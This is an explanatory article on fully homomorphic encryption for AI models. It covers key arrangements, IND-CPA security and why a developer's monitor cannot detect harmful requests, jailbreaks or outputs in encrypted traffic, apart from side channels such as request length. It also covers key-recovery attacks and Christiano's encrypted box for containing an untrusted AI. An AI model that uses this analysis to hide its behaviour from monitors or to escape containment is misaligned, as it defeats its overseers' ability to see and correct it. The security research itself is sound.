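# AI models whose outputs only a keyholder can read: what homomorphic encryption guarantees and what it hides from the developer

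## How a server computes on data it cannot read, and who can hold the key

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation on encrypted data and gives an encrypted result. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before working on it. Under FHE, a machine can run a whole program, including an AI model, without decrypting the data. The machine's owner sees long lists of random-looking numbers go in and come out, and only the holder of a secret key can read the result.

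Some writers on AI safety have proposed running a powerful AI under homomorphic encryption, so that nothing it produces can reach the world until a keyholder decrypts it. Cryptographers and a few companies want to use the same technique to offer AI services whose providers cannot read what users type. Both uses can prevent the developer (the organisation that trained the model and answers for its behaviour) from seeing what its own model is doing. Developers rely on monitoring a deployed model's inputs and outputs to find misuse and failures and to act on them. Whether encryption interferes with this monitoring depends partly on how the encryption works and mostly on who has the key.

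### Keys, ciphertexts and a toy example

Plaintext is data in readable form, and a ciphertext is the same data in encrypted form. The secret key is the number, or list of numbers, needed to turn a ciphertext back into plaintext, and the keyholder is whoever has it. The client is whoever sends requests to the model, whether a person or an organisation. The server is the party whose machines run the model, and it may or may not be the developer.

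FHE uses an evaluation key, which ordinary encryption lacks. This key is public, is made from the secret key, and lets the server compute on ciphertexts but not read them. It can be very large. The server for the encrypted language model that the Belgian company Belfort put online in November 2026 needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for each secret key, according to the company's *Current limitations* page.

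A small example shows how anyone can do arithmetic on numbers they cannot see. Let the secret key be s = 5, and let all arithmetic be modulo 1000, so that only the last three digits of any result count. To encrypt a digit m, the client picks a random number a and a small random error e, and sends the pair

(a, 5a + 100m + e).

To encrypt 2, suppose the client draws a = 123 and e = 3. The second number is 615 + 200 + 3 = 818, so the ciphertext is (123, 818). To encrypt 3, suppose it draws a = 456 and e = −2. Then 2280 + 300 − 2 = 2578, which leaves a remainder of 578, so the ciphertext is (456, 578).

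The server now adds the two pairs, number by number, and gets (579, 396). It does this without using the key and cannot read the values it has added. The keyholder decrypts by multiplying the first number by 5 and subtracting the result from the second: 396 − 2895 = −2499, which is 501 modulo 1000. The nearest multiple of 100 is 500, so the answer is 5. The extra 1 is the sum of the two errors, 3 and −2.

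The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows, which is most of what a neural network needs. Suppose a model with weights 3 and 1 must compute 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 on the encrypted digits 2 and 3. The server triples the first pair, adds the second, and gets (825, 32). The keyholder computes 32 − 4125 = −4093, which is 907 modulo 1000 and rounds to 9, the right answer.

Without the errors, the scheme would offer no security. If e were always zero, anyone who knew that (123, 815) encrypts a 2 could subtract 200 from 815 and divide the resulting 615 by 123 to get the key. With an unknown error in every ciphertext, each equation an attacker can write down is slightly wrong. The toy scheme is still insecure, because an attacker can try all thousand possible keys. Real schemes keep the same form but use far larger keys and ciphertexts. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and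 colleagues, 2026) runs the language model Llama-2-7B with a scheme in which a ciphertext is the pair (a, −a·sk + message + error). The sign of one term differs from the toy, and each symbol stands for a polynomial, typically with 65,536 coefficients. Finding the key then means solving an enormous system of slightly wrong equations, a problem called ring learning with errors, for which cryptographers know no efficient method. The difficulty of this problem is the basis for the scheme's formal guarantee, IND-CPA security, which means that nobody without the secret key can tell which of two chosen messages a ciphertext contains.

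### Noise and bootstrapping

Cryptographers call the accumulated error noise. Adding ciphertexts adds their noise, and the toy scheme tolerates a total of up to 49 before rounding gives the wrong digit. Multiplying two ciphertexts increases the noise faster. The two ciphertexts above hide the values 203 and 298, whose product is 60,494. The product of the scaled messages, 200 and 300, accounts for 60,000 of this. The remaining 494 comes almost entirely from multiplying each error by the other scaled message (3 × 300 and −2 × 200). Dividing by 100 to return to the original scale gives 604.94, which is a 6 with noise of about 5. The noise compounds over a long chain of multiplications because each step multiplies the existing error by a new message.

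The modulus also limits how many multiplications are possible. The product 60,494 does not fit under a modulus of 1000, so the scheme would have to start with a modulus of 100,000. Dividing by 100 then shrinks the modulus to 1000 along with the value, and the product of a second multiplication would no longer fit. Real schemes likewise start with a very large modulus, which shrinks with every multiplication. The number of multiplications still possible is the ciphertext's level.

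The server also uses the evaluation key when it multiplies ciphertexts. The product of two ciphertexts no longer has the simple two-number form, and decrypting it would involve the square of the secret key (25, in the toy). The evaluation key includes an encrypted version of that square, which the server can use to rewrite the product as an ordinary ciphertext under the original key. Park and colleagues note that the client can safely make this material public.

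When the level reaches zero, the server must either stop computing or perform bootstrapping, a computationally intensive step that reduces the noise in a ciphertext relative to the modulus so that computation can continue. Decryption is itself a computation, so the server can carry it out under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key that the client supplied among the evaluation keys. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message with room for more multiplications, and the message never appears in readable form. Some noise remains, and in the scheme most used for AI, each bootstrapping also adds a little approximation error.

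A shallow model can do without bootstrapping. Math ∩ Programming's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026) describes a three-layer network for detecting credit-card fraud that needs none and loses about 2 bits of precision to encryption. A language model has dozens of layers with many multiplications in each. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) explains that bootstrapping often takes more time than anything else in such a model.

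### Why the model needs polynomials

The scheme is CKKS, named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It computes on approximate real numbers. Where the toy example rounds 501 to 5, CKKS would return 5.01, leaving the noise in the result as another rounding error, which neural networks generally tolerate. It can also pack up to 32,768 numbers into a single ciphertext of the usual size and operate on all of them at once.

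*HEAT* (Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues, 2026) notes that the only native operations CKKS offers on those packed numbers are addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the numbers along the row so that neighbours can be added together. These operations are enough for matrix multiplication. But a language model also uses functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. CKKS has neither exponentials nor division. Functions built only from addition and multiplication are polynomials, so engineers replace softmax and similar functions with polynomials that approximate them.

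A polynomial can closely approximate a function such as the exponential only over a limited range. Near zero, 1 + x + x²/2 works fairly well: at x = −0.5 it gives 0.625, and the true value is 0.607. At x = −5 it gives 8.5, and the true value is 0.007. The designer has to choose the range in advance because the server cannot read a value to check whether it falls outside. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, run the unencrypted model on sample text, record the largest and smallest values that reach each function, widen the range by a factor of 1.2 and fit a polynomial over it. This method relies on future inputs resembling the sample, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee that every input stays within range.

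A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which means more multiplications and usually more bootstrapping. Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest, and the range has to cover those too. Park and colleagues reduce these large values with two techniques from ordinary machine learning. They put a few special tokens before the prompt so that the most extreme values occur at those tokens, and they rotate the model's internal coordinates so that one large value becomes many moderate ones.

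To compute softmax itself, Fan and colleagues first divide the scores by a power of two, so that the exponential has to be accurate only over a short range. They then undo the division by repeatedly squaring the weights and rescaling them to sum to one. Each round has the effect of doubling the scores. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have squares of 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31, the weights softmax gives for scores twice as far apart. Rescaling requires division, which they handle with another polynomial. The other option is to change the model. *PowerSoftmax* proposes a variant of the attention mechanism that is easy to approximate with polynomials and that developers build in before training.

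### One token from prompt to answer

Suppose a client wants an encrypted Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters whose weights Meta has published, to continue a sentence. In the set-up Fan and colleagues describe, software on the client's device first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the token inside the model, and encrypts these lists. The device then sends the ciphertexts and the evaluation keys to the server and keeps the secret key.

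The server holds the model's weights in plaintext. It multiplies the encrypted embeddings by those weights, as in the toy sum with weights 3 and 1, to get three encrypted lists for each token, called its query, key and value (this key has nothing to do with encryption). The attention mechanism then compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to score how much each earlier token matters. The queries and keys are both encrypted, so this comparison requires the slower kind of multiplication. The polynomial version of softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which the server uses to blend the values. A further block of matrix multiplications and polynomials completes the layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 such layers. Whoever runs the server can see every operation and the model weights it uses, but not the data passing through.

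The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then produces its answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the server caches the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens. This cache is also encrypted, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) shows how to append each new token's entries to it with almost no overhead.

After the last layer, the server has an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary and has to pick one without seeing the scores. The result is an encrypted list with a 1 in the chosen token's place and 0 everywhere else. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the next step uses this list. If the vocabulary has four tokens and the third is chosen, the list is (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying the table of embeddings by it gives the third embedding. The list stays encrypted during the multiplication, so the server gets the right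 input for the next round without learning which token was chosen. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that Bel-0, the Belfort model, also makes the choice under encryption. The server therefore never has to send the scores back to the client and wait for a decision.

The client receives the encrypted token, decrypts it and looks up the word. The marker that ends an answer is also an encrypted token, so the server cannot tell from the ciphertexts whether the model has finished.

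A client does not have to encrypt the whole prompt. Park and colleagues' system accepts 4,096 input tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted. This suits prompts in which a long standard instruction precedes a few confidential lines. The server can read the standard part, but any value the model computes from both readable and encrypted tokens is encrypted, including the answer.

### Who can hold the key

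The arithmetic doesn't determine who makes the secret key, and different choices lead to very different arrangements. In *slytherin*, Intoci, Sav and colleagues (2023) built software for several of these arrangements, though for networks much smaller than today's language models.

Usually the client holds the key and the server can read the model. Intoci and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that has trained a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. A hospital encrypts its patients' records, the insurer runs the model on them, and the hospital decrypts the predictions. The insurer is both developer and server, and learns neither the records nor the predictions. The systems of Yu, Min, Fan, Park and their respective colleagues follow this pattern. Nearly all of them also assume a semi-honest server, one that runs the agreed computation correctly but tries to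 learn what it can. The weights stay with the server, so the client does not see them unless they are public.

The developer can hold the key instead. A company that wants to run a valuable model on rented machines can encrypt the weights before uploading them, so that the machines' owner can neither copy the model nor read its answers. A public demonstration, *fhe-llm-demo*, does this with a language model that has a vocabulary of 65 tokens and has memorised the answers to 20 questions. Both the weights and the questions are ciphertext on the rented machine. Scaling this up would take a lot of computation, because every multiplication by a weight becomes a multiplication of two ciphertexts. The developer can still read every request and every answer, because it has the key.

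Intoci and colleagues describe a variant in which the client runs the encrypted model on its own machine, using readable data, and gets an encrypted answer that only the developer can decrypt. To keep the answer private, the client needs the developer to decrypt it blindly, without learning what it is. In the toy example, the client could take the encrypted 5, which is (579, 396), and add a secret random digit, say 4, by adding 400 to the second number. The developer decrypts (579, 796), gets 9 and sends it back, and the client subtracts 4 to get 5. The developer does not learn the answer because only the client knows the random digit, which acts as a second key.

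A third party, such as an auditor, can also hold the key. Clients would then encrypt their requests with a public key, which lets anyone encrypt but not decrypt, and the third party would decide which answers to decrypt and for whom. Several parties can also split the key among them (in the toy, one might hold 2 and another 3, which add up to 5). In threshold decryption, a set number of these parties must cooperate to read anything. Intoci and colleagues use the strictest version, where all must take part. In their example, a group of organisations has jointly trained a model under encryption, so no member has ever seen the weights. A client encrypts its data with the group's public key, the group runs the model, and the members together convert the encrypted answer into one that the client's key can decrypt. The client's data stays secret as long as at least one member refuses to join in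 an improper decryption.

| Arrangement | Who holds the secret key | Who can read the weights | Who can read the inputs | Who can read the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model, encrypted requests | Client | Developer and server | Client | Client |
| Encrypted model on a rented machine | Developer | Developer | Developer, and whoever wrote the request | Developer, and anyone it passes the answer to |
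| Encrypted model on the client's machine | Developer | Developer | Client | Client, if the developer decrypts blindly |
| Key with a third party | Third party | Developer, and the server unless the weights are encrypted | Client and third party | Third party, and anyone it passes the answer to |
| Key split among several developers | All of them together | All of them together | Client, or all developers together | Client, or all developers together |

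In any of these arrangements, hiding a model's answers from its developer requires encrypting the requests too, under a key the developer does not have. Encrypting the output alone would achieve nothing, because anyone who has both the weights and the request in readable form can run the model without encryption and read the answer. A developer nearly always has readable weights, since it trained the model.

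A developer cannot read its model's exchanges only when someone else holds the key or, with blind decryption, an equivalent secret. It can still monitor as well as before if it encrypts its own model to protect it from a cloud company. But when it runs an unencrypted model for clients who hold their own keys, it cannot read any of their exchanges, even if it owns the model, the weights and the machines.

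Who can read the data Bel-0 processes depends on who has the secret key, not on the computation. Belfort's chief executive, Laurens De Poorter, writes in the announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026), that only the user holds the key to read the answer. That is true of the design but not yet of the public preview. To avoid storing 45 GB of evaluation keys per user, Belfort has all users of the preview share one secret key, and it has published the seed that generates the key. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview, including Belfort, can decrypt it, so the company tells people to use only test data. Testers have also run the system with their own secret keys, and in those runs Belfort's servers carried out the same computation on data that Belfort could not read.

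## What the encryption guarantees and what it leaves unprotected

IND-CPA stands for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers define it through a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates a secret key and the public material that goes with it, including the evaluation key, and gives the attacker everything except the secret key.
2. The attacker encrypts any messages it likes and computes on the ciphertexts.
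3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and gives both to the referee.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The attacker guesses which message the ciphertext contains.

An attacker who guesses without looking at the ciphertext wins half the time. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can beat one half by more than a negligible margin. A margin is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or 1 over any other fixed power of n as the key length n grows. Designers usually choose keys for which the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

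The attacker can choose messages as simple as "yes" and "no", so encryption must be randomized. Otherwise the attacker could encrypt both words and see which result matched the referee's ciphertext. In the toy scheme, the random number *a* prevents this, because a 2 becomes (123, 818) one time and a different pair the next.

### Why a monitor without the key does no better than chance

Suppose a developer runs its model for clients who hold their own keys, and wants a monitor that flags harmful requests using only the ciphertexts. The monitor could be a simple statistical test or a large AI model trained on millions of labelled ciphertexts. Let t be its true-positive rate, the share of harmful requests it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of benign requests it flags.

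An attacker in the IND-CPA game could use this monitor to win. It would submit a harmful request and a benign one of equal length, run the monitor on the ciphertext it got back, and guess "harmful" whenever the monitor raised a flag. Half the time the ciphertext contains the harmful request, and the guess is right with probability t. The other half of the time it contains the benign one, and the guess is right with probability 1 − f. The attacker therefore wins with probability

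½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f).

A monitor that flagged 60% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones would win the IND-CPA game 75% of the time. If the scheme is IND-CPA secure, any feasible monitor must flag harmful and benign requests at the same rate, up to a negligible difference. The developer can flag everything, nothing or a random sample. If one request in a thousand is harmful, about one in a thousand flagged requests will be harmful too.

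The same limit applies to a monitor that also sees the encrypted answer and every encrypted value inside the model. The server computes all of these from the encrypted request, the weights and the evaluation key. The attacker in the game has the same inputs, so it could run the model on the referee's ciphertext and pass the results to the monitor. The developer therefore cannot tell whether its model refused a request, gave dangerous instructions or produced nonsense. Collecting ciphertexts over a long conversation multiplies the attacker's margin by at most the number collected, so a negligible margin remains negligible even with a million ciphertexts.

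Min and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, can succeed against an encrypted model without the server detecting it.

The result holds only if the two messages have equal length, the whole request is encrypted, and the developer does not have the secret key. Encryption does not hide length; in the toy scheme, a ten-digit message takes ten pairs. Some jailbreaks fill the prompt with long examples, so a monitor could learn something from the size of a request unless clients pad all requests to the same size. The Bel-0 preview fails the condition on the secret key because Belfort has published the seed for its shared key.

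The monitor must also learn nothing from what the client does after decrypting an output. If a client requests an answer one token at a time and stops when it decrypts the end marker, the server learns the answer's length, and a very short answer may well be a refusal. A client who immediately sends another request of almost the same size may be rewording one that the model refused. IND-CPA does not cover such clues, because the attacker in its security game never sees anyone act on a decrypted message.

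### Servers that depart from the agreed computation

IND-CPA guarantees secrecy but not correctness. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model from the one the client requested and return the result as a valid encryption. A client could therefore pay for a large model and get answers from a small one. Belfort adds that conventional cloud AI services offer no proof of correct computation either. This also matters to anyone who wants to use encryption to contain an AI, because a keyholder who decrypts an answer has no cryptographic evidence of which model wrote it. Proofs of correct computation could provide that evidence, but they would require more computing.

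A server can also change an answer without reading it. The toy ciphertext (579, 396) encrypts a 5. If the server adds 100 to the second number, the keyholder gets 601 after decryption and reads it as a 6, with no sign that anyone interfered.

If the server can alter ciphertexts and watch how the client reacts, it can learn to read them. Suppose the toy server sends (1, 54) instead of a real answer, and later sends (1, 56). The client subtracts the key from the second number in each pair and gets 49, which rounds to 0, and then 51, which rounds to 1. If the client visibly treats the two answers differently, the server can infer that the key lies between 4 and 6, so it must be 5. By starting with wider gaps and halving them, the server could find any key in the toy scheme in about ten tries. A real key has thousands of coefficients and would take many more tries.

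A language model allows a cruder version that doesn't need the key. The server can compute, under encryption, whether a request mentions a particular drug, and use the encrypted result to garble the answer if it does. The server can't read that result, but if the client sends the request again, the server can infer that it probably mentioned the drug. A developer could look for harmful requests the same way, but it would be deliberately spoiling its clients' answers to find out what they had asked, which users of the encryption trust it not to do.

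No FHE scheme can give the strongest protection against altered ciphertexts. That protection would prevent anyone from turning one valid ciphertext into another with a related meaning, which is how FHE computes on encrypted data. Research usually avoids this problem by assuming a semi-honest server. Min and colleagues assume one too, but allow the client to send malicious prompts. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for encrypted classification, assumes that both sides follow the protocol and explicitly excludes malformed ciphertexts.

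The assumption is reasonable for a company that has a reputation to protect and whose clients would notice garbled answers. It is weaker for a hacked server, or one whose operator has been ordered to find a particular person's requests.

### What a client can learn about the model

IND-CPA security protects the client's data from the server, but the model's weights need separate protection from the client. In the toy scheme, the client encrypted 2 and 3 with errors 3 and −2. The server applied its secret weights, w₁ and w₂, and returned (825, 32), which the client decrypts to 907, an answer of 9 with an error of 7. Because the client knows its inputs and their errors, it can solve 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 9 and 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 7 to find that the weights are 3 and 1.

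The client learns from the answer that 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 9. Weights of 3 and 1 fit this equation, and so do weights of 0 and 3. But the server applied the same weights to the errors, so the client also learns from the leftover noise that 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 7. Only 3 and 1 satisfy both equations, so the client now knows the model's weights.

A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result. The server can achieve this by adding a fresh encryption of zero, with a much larger error, just before it returns the answer. The answer is still 9, but the new error hides the 7, and the first number of the pair, which also depends on the weights, becomes random. The extra noise uses up some of the ciphertext's precision. In a language model, the noise passes through dozens of layers and many rounds of bootstrapping, so the client would not get equations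 as simple as these. That makes an attack harder but doesn't prove that the weights are safe.

Even with perfect circuit privacy, the client still sees the model's answers. In model extraction, a client sends many requests, records the answers and trains a copy of the model on them. Wei and colleagues treat this as an existing risk for every prediction service, encrypted or not, and examine whether a faster design increases it. In their example of a chest X-ray service, the user runs a public image model on their own device and encrypts only its output. The server then runs a small private predictor on the ciphertext. This design cuts the time for one prediction to between 0.4 and 2.2 seconds, but it also gives anyone trying to copy the system the public image model. In the attacks they tested, having that model gave no significant advantage.

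Encryption removes one defence against extraction. A developer who can read requests can look for the systematic patterns of someone copying the model. By the argument about monitors, a developer who sees only ciphertexts cannot tell those requests from ordinary ones by their content. The developer can still limit how many requests each account makes and how much information each answer contains. A server that returns only the chosen token, as Bel-0 does, gives a copier less information than one that returns a probability for every option.

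### How sharing a decrypted answer can reveal the key

If a keyholder decrypts a model's CKKS-encrypted outputs and shares them with someone else for checking, the shared outputs can reveal the secret key. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio demonstrated this in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021).

The toy ciphertext (579, 396) decrypts to 501 before rounding. Suppose the keyholder publishes 501. Anyone who has the ciphertext knows that the keyholder computed 396 − 579s and got 501 modulo 1000. Rearranging gives

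579s = 396 − 501 = −105, which is 895 modulo 1000.

Multiplying 579 by 19 gives 11,001, which is 1 modulo 1000. Multiplying both sides by 19 therefore leaves s on the left and 17,005 on the right, so s = 5.

If the keyholder had rounded first and published 500, the same steps would have given 579s = 896 and a wrong key of 24. The scheme's security depends on attackers not knowing the errors, and the unrounded result contains the error.

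In an exact scheme, the keyholder removes the noise by rounding each result to a permitted value. CKKS has no set of permitted values, so its results keep the noise. Li and Micciancio's attack is passive, meaning the attacker alters nothing and only needs to see a ciphertext and its raw decryption. They tested it on the main open-source libraries of the time, including HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE, and recovered complete keys in modest running times after ordinary computations such as means, variances and the logistic function.

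CKKS is still IND-CPA secure, because the attacker in the IND-CPA game never sees a decryption. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, now known as IND-CPA-D (the D stands for decryption). The attacker submits many pairs of messages, and the referee encrypts either the first of every pair or the second of every pair. The attacker can have the referee compute on these ciphertexts and decrypt any result that would be the same in both cases, since such a result should not help the attacker tell the cases apart. With plain CKKS the attacker wins, because the decryption includes noise.

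The keyholder's standard defence is to add random noise to each result before sharing it. If the keyholder in the toy example adds 20 and publishes 521, the attacker's equation gives a key of 625. An attacker could still try every plausible amount of noise when there is only one number to guess, but a real ciphertext has fresh noise in each of its thousands of coefficients.

*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell, 2022) proves how much noise is enough for IND-CPA-D security, and that a keyholder cannot safely use much less. The noise has to be large compared with the worst error that the computation could produce, and each doubling of the noise removes one bit of precision.

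Adding only enough noise to hide the typical measured error, which is usually far smaller than the worst case, can fail to protect the secret key. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Guo and colleagues (2024) recovered a key from the OpenFHE library using a single shared output. But for a deep language model, noise sized to the worst case may obscure the values that the keyholder wants to share.

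Rounding does not fully protect the key either. Suppose the toy server knows that (123, 818) contains a 2. It multiplies the ciphertext by 16 and by 17 and persuades the keyholder to publish the rounded results. The correct last digits are 2 (from 32) and 4 (from 34), but the keyholder publishes 2 and 5. The error stayed below 50 when multiplied by 16 and exceeded 50 when multiplied by 17, so it must be 3. Subtracting 200 and 3 from 818 leaves 615, and dividing by 123 gives the key.

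*Attacks Against the IND-CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon et al., 2024) uses wrong decryptions of this kind to break implementations of all the major exact schemes. The attacks work only when decryption fails noticeably often. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Alexandru et al., 2024) responds by proposing that users declare in advance which computations they will run, set the parameters for those computations, and claim security only for them. This is a sensible engineering rule, but it again relies on the server to run the computations it agreed to.

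For monitoring, the danger depends on what the keyholder shares and with whom. Sharing only the text of an answer is fairly safe as long as the decryption is reliable, because the text in effect rounds the decrypted numbers and leaves out their noise.

Some monitors work better if they receive more than text, such as the scores the model gave to other tokens or the values inside its layers. If a keyholder decrypts these and sends them raw to a developer who also runs the server, the developer has both the ciphertexts and their decrypted values. It can then work out the key and read everything the client has encrypted under it, including exchanges the client never chose to share. The keyholder can avoid this by adding enough noise, or by using a monitor that has no access to the ciphertexts and will not pass the values on. Changing keys often would limit how much a recovered key exposes, but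 each change requires a new set of very large evaluation keys.

Threshold decryption has the same problem, because the parties have to show each other partial results. If two parties hold 2 and 3 as shares of the toy key, the first contributes 2 × 579, which is 158 modulo 1000. Anyone who sees 158 can multiply it by 19 to get 3002, which is 2 modulo 1000, the first party's share. Each party therefore has to add noise to its contribution before sending it.

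### The lattice problem and the discoveries of 2026

All of these guarantees assume that ring learning with errors is hard to solve. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for training AI to attack the problem, describes its simpler form, learning with errors. The attacker has to find the key s from many slightly wrong equations. These are like the equations in the toy scheme, except that s is a long list of numbers.

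The ring version uses polynomials instead of lists, which makes keys smaller and computation faster. Both versions are lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding the secret amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried and failed to solve them. FHE also relies on the assumption that publishing the evaluation key, which contains the secret key encrypted under itself, reveals nothing. This assumption does not follow from the hardness of ring learning with errors.

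In 2026 AI began to find new attacks on lattice cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme not yet in use. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and breaks the smaller version of the scheme in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. CKKS relies on a different lattice problem.

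On 30 November, Anthropic published a result that does concern ring learning with errors. Its AI had found a quantum algorithm for problems on the kind of structured lattice used by CKKS and the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, gives the time as roughly n^(log n) when the lattice has a fixed number of components, where n is the degree of the polynomials. With constants left out, that is 2⁶⁴ for n = 256 and 2²⁵⁶ for n = 65,536, whereas an exponential time of 2ⁿ would be 2²⁵⁶ and 2^65,536 for the same values of n.

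The constants are so large that CIRG estimates even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main American standards. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) still concluded that ring learning with errors can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, because constants often improve. After the paper came out, he added that the running time also grows exponentially with the number of components, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

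These estimates do not carry over directly to FHE. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. CKKS typically uses n = 65,536 and very few components, so it cannot rely on the exponential growth that protects schemes with many. Its modulus is also much larger relative to its errors, which generally makes the underlying problem easier. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the modulus, the size of the errors and the number of components all strongly affect whether an attack works. However, n^(log n) is much larger at the degree CKKS uses. The attack is probably far from feasible against FHE too, but confirming this would take a separate calculation, because CIRG's covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

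CIRG also mentions, in a footnote, separate attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. The attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are. They deserve attention from users of FHE because they would not require a quantum computer. CIRG does not estimate how much computation they would take in practice.

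If structured lattices did become unsafe, FHE would be harder to adapt than ordinary encryption. Aaronson expects post-quantum cryptography to fall back on unstructured lattices, which require larger keys. But CKKS needs the ring structure to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, and without packing, encrypted language models would be far slower than they already are. Switching also wouldn't protect old data, because a server that had kept its clients' ciphertexts could read them once a practical attack appeared.

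The US government's warning of 2 December seems to concern something else. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), AI labs confirmed on 5 December that they had found flaws in encryption and said they were working with the government to address them.

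No public information links these undisclosed discoveries to lattices. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that they are distinct from Anthropic's lattice research. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but other evidence supports her claim. The NSA was urging people to use ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are lattice schemes. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that on 7 December the *New York Times* named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

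The systems around FHE often use elliptic curves, although FHE itself does not. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects many internet connections and authenticates much of the software that people download. An attacker who could forge an elliptic-curve signature might give a client a fake version of the encryption program, which would receive every prompt before encryption and could copy the secret key.

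## The view that encrypted outputs keep a powerful AI contained

Encryption that hides a model's behaviour from a monitor also limits how the model can affect anyone who lacks the key. Some writers on AI safety want to use this property to run an untrusted AI. Their plan is a form of boxing, which means restricting an AI's contact with the outside world.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed such a box in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), soon after Craig Gentry found the first FHE scheme. He imagined someone with the design for a very capable, self-improving AI that may be dangerous. They want to use it to produce a second AI that is provably safe, or "friendly" in the language of the time. Running the first AI on an isolated computer might not contain it, because every computer gives off heat and radiation, and it is hard to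 know what a superintelligence could do with them.

Christiano's solution treats the AI's code as data. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, takes the encrypted code as input and executes it without decrypting it. The AI writes its answer to an encrypted output channel, and the operator then deletes the AI. Next, a verifier program checks the answer under encryption and produces one encrypted bit, which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The keyholder decrypts only this bit. If it is 0, nobody reads the answer. If it is 1, the operator runs the new, certified AI under encryption, and the keyholder decrypts its output.

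The same procedure works for any problem whose answers a program can check. Suppose the AI must find two whole numbers greater than 1, smaller one first, whose product is 8,051. If the AI writes 83 and 97, the verifier multiplies them, gets 8,051 and returns a 1, and the keyholder can decrypt the pair. If the AI writes a message to the keyholder instead, the verifier returns a 0 and the message stays unread. This problem has only one right answer, so the AI can only supply it or fail to. Christiano noted that when several answers would pass, the AI gains some influence by choosing among them.

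He claimed that an AI run this way has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". The proof reuses the earlier argument about monitors, replacing the two requests with a dangerous AI and a harmless program of the same length. If a fire in the data centre were noticeably more likely while the AI ran than while the harmless program did, an attacker could win the IND-CPA game by watching for fires, which a secure scheme rules out. The same reasoning applies to any other detectable event, so the operator does not need a list of everything the AI might try.

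The server also performs the same operations whatever the encrypted data contains. In the comments on his post, Christiano pointed out that an encrypted program cannot even make the machine pause. Fixed operations make ordinary programs extremely slow, because the server has to process every memory location at every step to avoid revealing which one the program is using. One commenter estimated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower. Neural networks largely avoid this problem because they perform the same additions and multiplications for every input.

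### Trask's encrypted network

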